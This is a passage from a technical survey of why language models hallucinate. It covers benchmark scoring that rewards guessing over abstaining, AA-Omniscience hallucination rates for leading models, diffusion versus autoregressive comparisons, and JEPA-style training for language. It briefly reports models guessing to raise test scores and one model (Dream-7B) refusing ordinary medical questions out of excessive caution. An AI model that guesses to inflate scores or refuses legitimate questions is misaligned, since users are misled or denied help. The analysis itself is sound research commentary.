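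Suppose two models each know the answers to 70 of 100 questions. The first abstains on the other 30. The second guesses and gets three of them right, so it scores 73 to the first model's 70 but makes 27 false statements. If developers choose between versions of a model by such scores, they will choose the one that guesses. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine grade answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but its instructions may place "I don't know" below a helpful reply that contains hallucinations.

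They propose telling the model, as part of each question, to answer only if it is more than t confident. A correct answer earns one point, abstaining earns zero and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). A model whose answer has a probability c of being right can then expect to score

c − (1 − c)·t/(1 − t),

which is positive only if c is greater than t. The penalty is 1 when t is 50% and 9 when t is 90%. At 75% it is 3, although the paper gives it as 2. With that penalty of 3, answering at 60% confidence loses 0.6 points on average, and answering at 80% gains 0.2. In the example above, even a penalty of 1 would reduce the second model's score to 46 and leave the first model's at 70.

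Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea that some national exams have used. Kalai and colleagues also want tests to state the confidence threshold for answering, because otherwise a cautious model and a bold one can each be best under a different unstated penalty. They want to change the tests that developers already compete on, since a few separate hallucination tests would not outweigh the many that reward guessing.

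This argument applies to other designs more directly than the theorem about pretraining does. A JEPA with a decoder, or a model trained against a critic, would also learn to guess if its developers selected it for accuracy alone. Kalai and colleagues show that guessing is the best strategy on most tests. But their evidence is indirect, because they did not train the same model under both kinds of grading, so they can't say how much of today's hallucination comes from the grading.

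"Why Language Models Hallucinate" points out that search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because a model that finds nothing can still score higher by guessing than by saying "I don't know". The paper also concedes that "correct", "incorrect" and "I don't know" are crude categories. A biography with one wrong date is better than one with ten, and a model can hedge, leave out a doubtful detail or ask what the user meant.

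Penalizing wrong answers can make refusing to answer score too well. The main score in *AA-Omniscience* subtracts wrong answers from correct ones, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 50%. A model that refused every question would have scored zero and come fourth out of the 36 models in the original test. The paper acknowledges this limitation, though no real model came close to refusing everything.

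Artificial Analysis also rewards abstaining in its general ranking. The version released in October 2026 gives 10% of the total weight to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and another 5% to avoiding hallucination (Artificial Analysis, 2026). For a model that gets half the questions right and abstains on the rest, a guess now raises the total score only if it is more than 50% likely to be correct.

Oddly, however, the formula can lower a model's score when the model learns more. A model that answers 80% of questions correctly, gets 10% wrong and declines to answer 10% scores 10.5 out of 15. If it learns the answers to a tenth of the questions it used to decline, its score falls slightly, to 10.47, because its wrong answers are now a larger share of the questions it doesn't get right.

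### How far leading models differ

AA-Omniscience gives models no documents or tools, and tells them to answer only if they are confident because abstaining is better than being wrong. Another model then grades each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. If p, i and a are the numbers of partially correct answers, incorrect answers and abstentions, then

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a).

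A rate of 50% means that when a model failed to give the full correct answer, it gave a wrong one half the time.

Artificial Analysis says the current version has 3,000 questions. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for Claude Opus 5.5. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, and its published scores imply a rate of about 57%. The last column below and the figures marked "about" are calculated from the published scores.

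| Model and effort setting | Correct answers | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers, as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48% | 4% | 2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | 11% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | about 65% | 50% | 17% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79% | about 57% | 12% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (max) | under 79% | 59% | over 12% |

Fable 5.2 has a higher hallucination rate than Opus 5.5 but gives fewer wrong answers, because it gets more questions right. Sensible guessing can also produce a high rate. Suppose that, out of 100 questions, a model is sure to get 60 right, has a 60% chance on each of another 25 and could only guess blindly at the last 15. If it answers the 25 and skips the 15, it gets 15 more right and 10 wrong. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions it doesn't get right, rises from zero to 40%, but its score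 rises from 60 to 65 if each wrong answer loses a point. Telling a model to answer only if "confident" doesn't specify whether 60% is enough, which is why Kalai and colleagues want the threshold stated.

The effort setting, which controls how much a model reasons before it answers, also differs between rows. "High" is the top setting for Argon, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), while the Claude and GPT models ran at "max". Each company defines its own settings, so the labels don't correspond to equal amounts of computation. The setting still affects the rate, which for Carbon is 11% at high effort and 4% at medium.

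Rates have also changed quickly within single companies. *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro boast best-in-class multimodal reasoning* reports a rate of 88% for Gemini 3 Pro on the earlier version of the test. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports that the rate for its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was 38 percentage points lower. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 86% for GPT-5.5 and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. By October, the newer GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 were both at 50%.

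Post-training is a plausible cause of these swings, but outsiders can't confirm it. Google did not disclose the architecture or training methods of Gemini 3 Pro, and OpenAI revealed little about how it built GPT-5.5, according to *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards*. Companies may have changed the network, the data and the rewards at once. Shared incentives alone can't explain the spread, since these companies compete on many of the same tests. Some of them may have given abstention more weight.

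The spread does show that a high hallucination rate is not a fixed property of today's commercial models. It also means that a lower rate from a new design would not be enough to show that the design reduced hallucination. If a JEPA-based system scored 4% on this test where an older language model had scored 11%, the design might be the cause, but Carbon's rate changes by that much when a user turns down its effort setting.

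## Do models that write in no fixed order hallucinate less?

A diffusion language model can write the end of a sentence before the beginning. If writing from left to right causes hallucination, such a model should produce fewer false statements than an autoregressive model that has learned the same facts. The best evidence comes from comparing diffusion and autoregressive models that researchers have matched as closely as they could.

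### How masked diffusion works

Training starts from ordinary text. The training program picks a share at random, say 40%, and replaces about that share of the tokens with a placeholder called a mask. The share ranges from almost none to almost all, so the model learns both to fill a single gap and to start from nearly nothing. The network receives the partly hidden text, z, and gives a probability to every possible token at each hidden position. *Blackboard Intelligence Can Surpass Autoregressive on Globally Constrained Problems* (2026) describes the training objective as cross-entropy over the masked positions. Averaged over m of them, it is

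L = −(1/m) Σ ln p(xᵢ | z),

where the sum covers the hidden positions and xᵢ is the original token at position i. Suppose the text is "In Warsaw, Poland" and both names are hidden. If the model gives "Warsaw" a probability of 0.5 and "Poland" 0.4, the loss is (0.69 + 0.92)/2 = 0.80.

To answer a question, the model starts with the prompt followed by a row of masks. On each pass it predicts every masked token but keeps only the most probable predictions. Suppose someone asks where Marie Curie was born, and the model has room for four tokens. It gives "In Warsaw, Poland" a probability of 48% and "In Paris, France" 44%, with the remaining 8% going to other French towns. The last token, taken on its own, is therefore more likely to be "France" (52%) than "Poland" (48%).

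| Pass | Text so far | Best guess for each hidden position | Token kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ■ ■ ■ ■ | In (95%), Warsaw (48%), comma (90%), France (52%) | In |
| 2 | In ■ ■ ■ | Warsaw (48%), comma (97%), France (52%) | comma |
| 3 | In ■ , ■ | Warsaw (48%), France (52%) | France |
| 4 | In ■ , France | Paris (85%) | Paris |

The model answers "In Paris, France", which is wrong, even though it gave the right answer the highest probability. A model with the same probabilities that wrote from left to right would have chosen "Warsaw" and then "Poland". With some other probabilities, writing from left to right would be the order that produces the wrong answer.

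Diffusion models are fast because they can fill several positions in one pass, but a guess can't depend on others made in the same pass. If the model had filled both gaps in the third pass, it would have written "In Warsaw, France".

Most of these models couldn't repair that answer. Their decoding rule only replaces masks, so a token stays once set. They also learn little about detecting wrong tokens, because every visible token in training came from the original text. LeCun's formula for how errors accumulate doesn't depend on the order of writing, so it also applies to a diffusion model that can't revise.

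### Two matched pairs

Guo and Tan (2026), in *Lost in Diffusion*, compared each of two diffusion models with an autoregressive counterpart. LLaDA-8B and Meta's LLaMA-3-8B have similar networks and similar scores on general tests, but their developers trained them separately on different data. Dream-7B and Qwen2.5-7B are a better match because Dream's developers started from Qwen's trained weights and continued training with masks. *DiffRetriever* (2026), which compares the same four models as search tools, also treats Dream and Qwen as the closest comparison. The match is still imperfect because Dream may have lost some facts during the extra training.

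Guo and Tan used three tests from HalluLens. The first has 5,000 short questions drawn from well-known and obscure Wikipedia pages. The second requires 250 long answers of up to 1,024 tokens. The third has questions about 2,000 species and medicines, invented by recombining real names, which the model should recognise as fake. Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the replies and agreed with human annotators about 88% of the time.

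| Result | LLaMA-3-8B | LLaDA-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Dream-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short questions declined | 28.7% | 21.4% | 18.1% | 27.0% |
| Wrong, out of short questions answered | 85.9% | 95.1% | 89.1% | 92.5% |
| Right, out of all short questions | 10.3% | 3.9% | 9.1% | 6.0% |
| Claims in long answers that Wikipedia supported | 40.8% | 27.1% | 37.6% | 34.5% |
| Invented names accepted as real | 73.4% | 87.1% | 94.1% | 98.5% |

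The second row shows the hallucination rate in this study, which is a different measure from AA-Omniscience's. All the rates are high, partly because these are small base models without post-training. The diffusion model had the higher rate in both pairs. The gap between Dream and Qwen is only 3.5 percentage points, but each model answered about 4,000 questions, and with that many, the choice of questions would rarely produce a gap of more than about 1.3 points by chance.

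Counting false answers gives a different result for the better-matched pair. Dream got about 68 of every 100 questions wrong, compared with 73 for Qwen, because it declined more often. It also got fewer right. Dream doesn't seem to be better at identifying questions it can't answer, since it accepted nearly every invented name. Some of its "refusals" may also have been answers that broke off early, because the grader had to class every reply as correct, incorrect or a refusal.

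LLaDA's results may have more to do with missing knowledge than with its order of writing. *Adaptive Guidance for Retrieval-Augmented Masked Diffusion Models* (Kim and Ye, 2026) reports that LLaDA answered 27.7% of the questions in TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test, with exactly the expected words, compared with 64.4% for a LLaMA model. When the researchers supplied relevant documents, the scores rose to 44.8% and 71.7%. On HotpotQA, where each question requires combining several facts, documents raised LLaMA's score from 15.0% to 21.2% but lowered LLaDA's from 15.7% to 6.5%. With documents, LLaDA had fewer exact matches than LLaMA on all five sets of questions, although Kim and Ye cite earlier work in which diffusion models used documents better than autoregressive ones.

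### The order in practice

LLaDA is also a poor test of free ordering. Guo and Tan traced its output and found that it wrote almost entirely from left to right, with an occasional token or two out of order. It keeps the tokens with the highest probability, which are nearly always the ones right after the text it has already written.

Dream instead fills the positions with the lowest entropy, where the probability is most concentrated on a few tokens, and doesn't have to fill a fixed number per pass. In answering a question about how the Teton Range and Jackson Hole are connected, it had filled in "Park" by pass 16 of 1,024, while the words just before it were still hidden. By pass 64, it had also filled in "canyons" and "Tetons" further along, with gaps around them. Dream is therefore the real test of writing out of order, and it still did worse than Qwen on most of the study's measures.

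Extra passes helped only Dream. Guo and Tan varied the number of passes on the long answers from 128 to 1,024. They scored the results by F1, which combines the share of claims that Wikipedia supports with the number of supported claims, capped at 32. LLaDA stayed at about 0.27, while Dream improved with each doubling. Setting fewer tokens at once can't fully explain Dream's gain, because LLaDA also went from eight tokens per pass to one and didn't improve. Guo and Tan credit Dream's freer order, which makes better use of text on both sides of a gap. But even with 1,024 passes, Dream scored 0.34, below Qwen's 0.39.

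### Broken text

Some of the diffusion models' errors are very different from the factual errors an autoregressive model might make, such as confidently stating a false birthday. Guo and Tan labelled 200 faulty outputs and found three recurring failures, sometimes more than one in the same output.

In premature termination, the model ends the text abruptly. Guo and Tan suggest this happens when it has written two parts of a sentence separately and can't join them. Premature termination affected 18% of LLaDA's faulty outputs and 13% of Dream's.

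Incomplete denoising leaves gaps or meaningless fragments. When asked for the crew size of a type of submarine, one model wrote "The U-107 class boats had a crew of" and gave no number. Another answer was just "ers" repeated over and over. Incomplete denoising was LLaDA's most common failure, at 60%, and affected 44% of Dream's faulty outputs.

In context intrusion, the model switches to an unrelated subject. One answer gave a common name for a mushroom and then explained how to find the area of a triangle. Guo and Tan think the model sometimes places a common token, such as a number or a piece of code, far ahead in the text and then has to write something that leads up to it. Context intrusion affected 58% of Dream's faulty outputs and 38% of LLaDA's. The difference fits this explanation, since Dream has more freedom to write ahead.

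Some of the gap between the diffusion and autoregressive models may come from broken text, such as strings of repeated syllables, which is a serious defect but not a plausible falsehood. The percentages describe only the 200 labelled outputs, so we can't tell from them how much of the gap broken text explains.

The length of the answers may have made this worse. The models had to fill blocks of up to 1,024 tokens, and Guo and Tan acknowledge that the models weren't trained to fill blocks that long. In everyday use, many diffusion models write shorter blocks one after another, which can make the text more stable. The study doesn't show how often they hallucinate when they write this way.

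### What post-training changes

Guo and Tan also tested versions trained to follow instructions, with mixed results. On short questions, the diffusion models still hallucinated more than their counterparts. LLaDA-8B's rate was 94.8% against LLaMA's 81.2%, and Dream-7B's was 93.1% against Qwen's 86.9%. But the diffusion models accepted fewer invented names, with LLaDA at 87.1% against LLaMA's 96.3% and Dream at 48.0% against Qwen's 79.6%.

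Dream's result seems to come from excessive caution. It often replied that it couldn't give information on medications, and it would presumably have said the same about a real medicine. Its long answers were just as cautious. Wikipedia supported 95% of Dream's claims, but Dream made only 23 claims in total, compared with Qwen's 13,281.

LLaDA2.0-mini provides the study's best evidence for diffusion. Its developers started from Ling-mini-2.0, an autoregressive model, so the two should share much of their knowledge. LLaDA2.0-mini accepted 39.3% of invented names, while Ling accepted 80.2%. It also hallucinated slightly less on short questions, 89.9% against 90.6%. Guo and Tan are cautious about the result on invented names because LLaDA2.0-mini used a few stock phrases for most of its refusals, with "As of now, there is no" appearing in 564 of 1,215. They can't tell whether it was better at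 recognising invented names or had just learned in post-training to refuse.

But LLaDA2.0-mini declined only 5.9% of the short questions about real subjects, barely more than Ling's 4.8%. This suggests it could at least tell a strange medicine from an ordinary Wikipedia topic, but post-training can teach an autoregressive model to do that too.

### Describing pictures

In *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models*, Atabuzzaman and Thomas (2026) found a diffusion model that hallucinated less than any autoregressive model they compared it with. They asked models to describe 500 photographs and checked whether the objects the models mentioned were in them. These descriptions are easier to verify than claims about general knowledge, because the photograph contains all the information the model needs.

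| Model | Order of writing | Mentioned objects not in the picture | Captions with at least one such object | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dream-VL | No fixed order | 11.7% | 23.2% | 76 |
| InternVL2.5 | Left to right | 12.6% | 28.0% | 84 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Left to right | 14.0% | 30.4% | 98 |
| LLaVA-Next | Left to right | 14.5% | 30.1% | 99 |
| LaViDa-LLaDA | No fixed order | 18.4% | 30.9% | 109 |
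| Dimple | No fixed order | 19.6% | 34.5% | 99 |

Dream-VL's results show that a diffusion model, in this case one built on Dream-7B, can do well at this task. But diffusion may not be the reason, since Dream-VL and InternVL2.5 also differ in their training. Dream-VL's captions were also shorter, which leaves less room for mistakes. Atabuzzaman and Thomas doubt that length explains the results, because another diffusion model, MMaDA, wrote even shorter captions and invented more objects. But when they halved the number of passes, Dream-VL's captions shrank to 56 words and its share of invented objects fell to 10.1%, a drop they attribute to the shorter text.

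Dimple and LLaVA-Next allow a closer comparison because they were trained on the same data. Dimple's rate of invented objects was higher, at 19.6% against 14.5% for LLaVA-Next. Atabuzzaman and Thomas then made Dimple write from left to right, one token at a time, without changing its weights. Its rate of invented objects fell to 16.2%, and the share of captions with language errors such as repetition or unnatural phrasing fell from 13.8% to 2.0%. The same change lowered LaViDa-LLaDA's rate of invented objects from 18.4% to 17.5%.

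Atabuzzaman and Thomas conclude that the order of writing mostly affects fluency and has little effect on hallucination. This is fair for LaViDa-LLaDA, but writing from left to right removed about two-thirds of the hallucination gap between Dimple and LLaVA-Next. Both models hallucinated less when they wrote from left to right, the opposite of what critics of sequential writing would expect.

Halving the number of passes raised the share of LaViDa-LLaDA's captions with language errors from 3.0% to 87.6%, but its rate of invented objects rose only from 18.4% to 18.9%. This suggests that neither clumsiness nor falsehood in a text is a good sign of the other.

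The researchers also asked yes-or-no questions about whether an object was in a picture. When they chose the absent objects at random, Dream-VL never answered yes for an absent object, but it missed 28% of the objects that were there. Qwen2.5-VL, which isn't a diffusion model, also made no false claims and missed 34%. In the hardest version, which asked about objects that often appear together, InternVL2.5 was right 85.2% of the time and Dream-VL 84.2%.

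### Models that can edit

A diffusion model may settle on an answer in its first pass, even though later passes could still change it. Atabuzzaman and Thomas gave LaViDa-LLaDA 1,000 multiple-choice questions about birds in which the right answer was short and the wrong ones were long. It got 6.4% right. Its guess on the first of eight passes matched its final answer 97.3% of the time, although it usually didn't set the answer token until the last pass.

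Newer models can also replace tokens they have already set. *LLaDA2.1* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Ant Group that uses two confidence thresholds. On each pass, the model finds the most likely token for every position. If the position is hidden, the model fills it with this token when the token's probability is above the first threshold. If the position already holds a different token, the model replaces it when the new token's probability is above the second threshold.

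Suppose the model has written "In Warsaw, France" and the second threshold is 90%. With "Warsaw" now in its input, it might give "Poland" a probability of 96% in the last position and replace "France". But if it has written "In Paris, France", the two names fit together and it may keep both. Editing is well suited to removing contradictions, but to correct a coherent falsehood, the model must also have learned the right answer and give it enough probability to replace what it has written.

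To teach the model to edit, Bie and colleagues replace some tokens in real text with random ones and train it to restore the originals. This training may not carry over well to factual errors, because a plausible wrong date doesn't look out of place the way a random token usually does.

They tested LLaDA2.1 on 33 benchmarks, of which TriviaQA is the closest to a test of factual recall.

| TriviaQA score | Small version | Large version |
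|---|---|---|
| Ling 2.0 (autoregressive) | 55.6 | 69.8 |
| LLaDA2.0 (no editing) | 51.3 | 66.9 |
| LLaDA2.1 (editing, quality mode) | 54.2 | 72.9 |

The large LLaDA2.1 scored higher than its autoregressive relative, so diffusion models aren't inherently weak at factual recall. We can't attribute all of the improvement over LLaDA2.0 to editing, because the developers also trained the newer model further and added reinforcement learning.

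A narrower experiment tested one kind of editing in LLaDA2.1, which writes in blocks and has an optional setting that lets it revise earlier blocks after writing later ones. With this setting, the large model's score on a set of logic puzzles rose from 84.2 to 88.2, and it solved 21 of 30 problems in a mathematics competition, up from 19. TriviaQA scores changed by only 0.1 points for both the large and small models. Trivia answers are short and leave little earlier text to revise, so a biography would be a better test. Still, the results fit the idea that revision helps most when one part of an answer constrains another.

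SQuAD 2.0 comes closer to testing whether a model abstains when it should, because it includes questions that the accompanying passage doesn't answer. The large LLaDA2.1 scored 90.8 and Ling 81.3, but the autoregressive Qwen3-30B scored 89.5, so LLaDA2.1's advantage over Ling probably isn't due to diffusion.

Bie and colleagues found that writing many tokens at once causes more errors than autoregressive writing, and that these errors make the model less confident in later passes. They think autoregressive models are less affected by having to continue their own text, and can correct themselves through long chains of reasoning. They present editing as a way to fix the errors of parallel writing while keeping its speed. Guo and Tan left it to future work to test whether models that can edit hallucinate less.

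### Commercial models

Companies that offer diffusion models have mostly promoted their speed. The Decoder's *Inception launches Mercury 2, the first diffusion-based language reasoning model* describes Mercury 2, from the startup Inception, as the first diffusion model built for reasoning. Inception compared it to an editor who revises a whole draft at once, and reported a speed of about 1,000 tokens a second. Inception's *Introducing Mercury 2.5* claims that the successor's quality is comparable to that of GPT-5.6 Luna at low effort, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5. Those three models are inexpensive and well behind the leading ones, and the claim is about general quality rather than truthfulness.

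Google's DiffusionGemma is a closer comparison because it builds on Gemma 4, an autoregressive family that includes a model of the same size. In *DiffusionGemma*, O'Donoghue and Flennerhag (2026) say that it writes up to four times as fast and can correct its own mistakes as it refines a block of 256 tokens. But they say its overall quality is lower, and they recommend the standard Gemma 4 when quality matters most.

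NVIDIA's *DiffusionGemma 26B A4B IT* gives scores for both models. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, DiffusionGemma got 77.6% right and Gemma 4 got 82.6%. On the 2026 AIME, a mathematics competition, DiffusionGemma got 69.1% and Gemma 4 got 88.3%. Neither test rewards a model for declining to answer, so the scores don't show which model guesses more when it doesn't know a fact. A test such as AA-Omniscience would measure that directly.

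O'Donoghue and Flennerhag give Sudoku as an example of what diffusion does well. Every number in a Sudoku depends on numbers elsewhere in the grid, including ones the model hasn't filled in yet. A version of DiffusionGemma given extra training on the game could solve the puzzles. A stranger's birthday has no such connection to the words around it, so writing the rest of the sentence first gives the model no clue to the date.

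DiffusionGemma also writes longer texts partly in order. According to Google's *DiffusionGemma the developer guide*, it finishes a block of 256 tokens, fixes that text in place, and starts the next block. It can revise within a block, but an error that remains when the block is finished becomes part of the context for everything after it, as in an autoregressive model.

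## Does predicting representations work for language, and does it reduce false output?

A JEPA predicts a single embedding for the missing part of an input. This works well for a hidden wheel in a photograph of a car, because the plausible wheels look much alike. It can be a worse fit for a gap in a sentence, which may have several good fillings with little in common.

### The averaging problem

Suppose a text says which city a company has its head office in, but the name is hidden. The surrounding words leave a 60% chance that it is Paris and a 40% chance that it is Lyon. To keep the numbers small, let embeddings have two dimensions, with "Paris" at (1, 0) and "Lyon" at (0, 1). A predictor that minimises squared error does best by predicting the average:

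0.6 × (1, 0) + 0.4 × (0, 1) = (0.6, 0.4).

Its expected loss is then 0.48, compared with 0.8 for predicting "Paris" exactly, so training favours the average over either real answer. If an unrelated city, Oslo, lies at (0.6, 0.5), it is 0.1 away from the prediction, while Paris is 0.57 away and Lyon 0.85. A system that answers with the nearest city would say "Oslo", even though nothing in the text supports it.

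A language model that had learned the same odds would assign 60% to Paris, 40% to Lyon and nothing to Oslo. It would sometimes output the wrong city, but only one the text made plausible. How often a JEPA would output "Oslo" depends on how its encoder arranges the cities. Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, which leaves far more empty space around an average. If no other city lay nearby, the answer nearest the average would be Paris.

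*The JEPA Paradox in Language* proves the general result. The expected loss is the squared distance between the prediction and the average target, plus the spread of the possible targets around that average. A better predictor reduces only the squared distance. If m words each have a probability of at least α, and their embeddings are at least Δ apart, the spread is at least α²·m(m − 1)·Δ²/2. For Paris and Lyon, m is 2, α is 0.4 and Δ² is 2, so the bound is 0.32. The actual spread is 0.48.

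The encoder can also lower the loss by moving the targets closer together. If Paris and Lyon each move halfway to their average, the loss falls from 0.48 to 0.12. If they meet, it falls to zero, but the embedding no longer shows which city the text named. Ambiguity therefore pushes a JEPA toward collapse. Predicting all the hidden words at once doesn't remove this pressure, because it comes from the squared error rather than the order in which words are generated. LeCun's general design has an extra input that selects one of the possible outcomes, but none of the language systems below uses it.

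### A JEPA trained only on text

The paper containing the proof also tests whether this happens in practice, using one JEPA trained on 100,000 photographs and another trained on 100,000 English sentences from the web. Both used a slow-moving target encoder, as I-JEPA does. The text version hid up to five short stretches of each sentence and predicted their embeddings.

They tracked the effective rank of the embeddings, which is roughly the number of directions in which they vary. The effective rank is 5 if the variation is spread evenly over five directions, and 1 if the variation all lies along one. The image model settled at about 4.8. The text model stayed near 4.7 for a while, became unstable at step 9,340 and ended at 1.6 on sentences it hadn't trained on. Five more text runs, each with a fresh sample of sentences, also collapsed.

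It is less certain that ambiguity caused the collapse. In the main run, the hidden embeddings were hard to predict from the visible words even while the embeddings still varied, so poor predictability came before the collapse. In the five repeat runs, however, the embeddings were nearly identical for the first third of training, varied more for a few epochs and then collapsed again. That early sameness could have caused the poor predictability.

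The researchers also estimated how much the possible targets varied, and found about twice as much variation for text as for images at the point where the text model became unstable. But they measured variation in text by filling each gap with other plausible words, and variation in images by adding slight noise to the same picture, which leaves out most of what a hidden patch could have contained. An effective rank below 5 is also very low for embeddings of 1,280 numbers, so even the image model was a poor example of its kind.

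A second experiment compared ways of training a text encoder on three million sentences. The researchers froze each encoder and tested its embeddings on two tasks: telling favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

| Training method | Film reviews | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|
| BERT (predicts hidden words) | 81.9% | 59.7% |
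| Barlow Twins, words hidden | 64.3% | 45.6% |
| VICReg, words hidden | 63.1% | 43.9% |
| BYOL, words replaced | 61.8% | 44.0% |
| BYOL, words hidden | 50.2% | 34.3% |
| Text JEPA | 50.0% | 33.3% |
| Guessing | 50% | 33% |

BYOL, like a JEPA, predicts the embedding of one version of a sentence from another version, using a target network that updates slowly. It did no better than guessing when both versions had gaps, but it learned something when one version was complete and the other had some words replaced. This supports the ambiguity explanation, since the second case had no gaps to fill. However, Barlow Twins and VICReg, which penalise collapse directly, worked even with gaps, so a better safeguard might have prevented the text JEPA's collapse. Neither method came close to BERT, though.

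The researchers expect SIGReg, the regulariser in LeJEPA, to prevent collapse but not to solve the averaging problem, though they haven't tested this. SIGReg controls the total spread of the embeddings, which includes both differences between contexts and differences between the possible answers in one context. That total can look right even if the context gives almost no information about the answer. The researchers don't rule out predicting embeddings for language, but they say the method has to keep different completions apart, for example with a contrastive loss or by predicting a distribution.

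### Adding a JEPA term to a language model

Huang, LeCun and Balestriero (2025), in *LLM-JEPA*, avoid much of the problem by keeping the ordinary next-token loss. They add a term for pairs of texts that express the same thing, such as a description of a search pattern and the pattern itself, written in a compact notation called a regular expression. The loss is

L = next-token loss + λ·d(Pred(Enc(description)), Enc(pattern)),

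where d is the cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two embeddings, and λ sets the weight of the new term. The language model itself serves as the encoder, and its embedding of a text is its internal state at the last token. For the predictor, the researchers append up to four special tokens to the description and let the same network process them. They block attention between the two texts so that the model can't simply copy from one to the other.

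| Task and model | Ordinary training | With the JEPA term |
|---|---|---|
| Regular expressions, Llama-3.2-1B from scratch | 54.4% | 60.6% |
| Regular expressions, Llama-3.2-1B fine-tuned | 57.3% | 71.5% |
| Regular expressions, OLMo-2-1B fine-tuned | 87.1% | 87.5% |
| School mathematics, Llama-3.2-1B fine-tuned | 32.4% | 36.4% |
| Database queries, Llama-3.2-1B fine-tuned | 47.5% | 50.6% |

In the first row, an answer counts as correct if it begins with the right expression, because a model trained from scratch on so little data didn't reliably learn to stop. Although Huang and colleagues used the learning rate that best suited ordinary training, the comparison still somewhat favours LLM-JEPA, because they tried 20 combinations of λ and the number of special tokens for it and reported the best.

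When trained on the embedding term alone, without the next-token loss, LLM-JEPA produced only empty output. With the next-token loss at a tenth of its normal weight, accuracy was 45.8%. The embedding term therefore can't replace next-token prediction. It is also used only during training, so LLM-JEPA writes one token at a time like any other autoregressive model, and LeCun's own objection to sequential writing applies to it.

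Replacing cosine distance with squared error lowered the score here only slightly, from 71.5% to 70.6%, as one would expect when the target is a complete expression rather than a gap that many words could fill. A contrastive loss lowered it much more, to 34.4%.

### Whether the gains hold up

Much of the gain on regular expressions seems to come from leaving out surplus symbols. *ER-JEPA* (Pu, Fan and Lian, 2026) sorted the errors of an ordinary fine-tuned Llama on 2,000 test questions. Llama got about 889 wrong on average, and in 718 of these the expression was too long. LLM-JEPA corrected 53% of the overlong expressions but only 21% of the wrong expressions of the right length. Leaving out surplus symbols can't explain the gain in training from scratch, where the scoring ignored anything after the right expression.

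Pu and colleagues also found that LLM-JEPA kept making mistakes after the embeddings of descriptions and expressions had become almost perfectly aligned. Their own system, ER-JEPA, stores earlier training examples and reuses them in later updates. With the same computation, it got 83.7% right, compared with 68.8% for LLM-JEPA, even though its embeddings were slightly less well aligned. When they applied the extra loss to current examples instead of stored ones, accuracy was still about 81%, so most of the improvement remained. These results show that a model can produce false output even when its embeddings closely match their targets.

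DLLM-JEPA adds a similar term to the training loss of the diffusion model LLaDA. According to *The JEPA Paradox in Language*, this raised accuracy on school mathematics from 39.5% to 44.9%, and from 42.6% to 61.3% when the prompt included four worked examples. As with LLM-JEPA, the original loss already trained the model to predict tokens, and DLLM-JEPA's developer reported no run without that loss.

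Sengupta (2026) reports a less encouraging result in *Representation Without Reward*, an audit carried out at JPMorgan Chase. Sengupta fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on two sets of regular-expression problems and compared 22 added objectives, mostly with three runs each. Nearly all the runs used LoRA, which reduces the computing resources needed by training small additional matrices instead of the original weights. Many of the objectives noticeably changed the model's embeddings, for example by making them vary more evenly across directions, but few changed its accuracy by more than the normal variation between runs.

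The largest gain was 2.5 percentage points, with a p-value of 0.003, meaning that a useless objective would produce a gap that large about three times in 1,000. But someone who tests 22 useless objectives and accepts any with a p-value below 0.10 will accept about two on average. The usual remedy is to divide the threshold by the number of tests. Sengupta reports that no gain remains significant after such a correction. That is true of the largest gain if the starting threshold is the common 0.05, which becomes 0.0023 when divided by 22, but not if it is 0.10, the level Sengupta uses for single tests, which becomes 0.0045. When Sengupta trained the same objective again, the gain was 2.0 points with a p-value of 0.09, so any real effect is probably small.

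That objective smooths the path of the model's internal states from one token to the next, which has little to do with LLM-JEPA. None of the 22 pairs a description with its expression. The closest match predicts the embedding of each half of the answer from the other half, using a slowly updated target encoder. It gained 0.6 points on one set of problems and nothing on the other. The audit is therefore evidence against adding JEPA-like terms in general, but it doesn't replicate LLM-JEPA, and Sengupta leaves a full test with paired texts to future work.

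Sengupta's baseline may be a bigger problem for LLM-JEPA than the 22 objectives. Ordinary fine-tuning of the same Llama model on the same synthetic problems reached 88.9%, while Huang and colleagues reported 57.3% for ordinary fine-tuning and 71.5% with the JEPA term. The two studies formatted and trained on the data differently, so the scores aren't strictly comparable. Still, when Huang and colleagues used OLMo, which reached 87.1% without the JEPA term, adding it gained only 0.4 points. The term may mostly help where ordinary fine-tuning works poorly.

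Boukhari (2026), in *Predict and Reconstruct*, found a similar pattern in a small text encoder trained on Wikipedia. Adding a JEPA loss to the prediction of hidden words spread the embeddings out more evenly, but accuracy hardly changed on three of four tasks and rose by about three points on the other. The embeddings also held less information about individual words. On film reviews, a probe for that information scored 66%, down from 75% without the JEPA loss. This may not matter for judging the tone of a review, but it might for recalling a name or a date, which Boukhari didn't test.

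### Answering questions about pictures

*VL-JEPA* (Chen, Shukor and colleagues, 2026) presents a system, which LeCun helped develop, that answers questions about a picture or video by predicting the embedding of the whole answer. A frozen V-JEPA 2 encoder processes the picture or video, and a predictor combines the result with the question and outputs one embedding. During training, the target is a text encoder's embedding of the correct answer. A separate decoder can turn the prediction into words, but the system uses it only when someone needs text.

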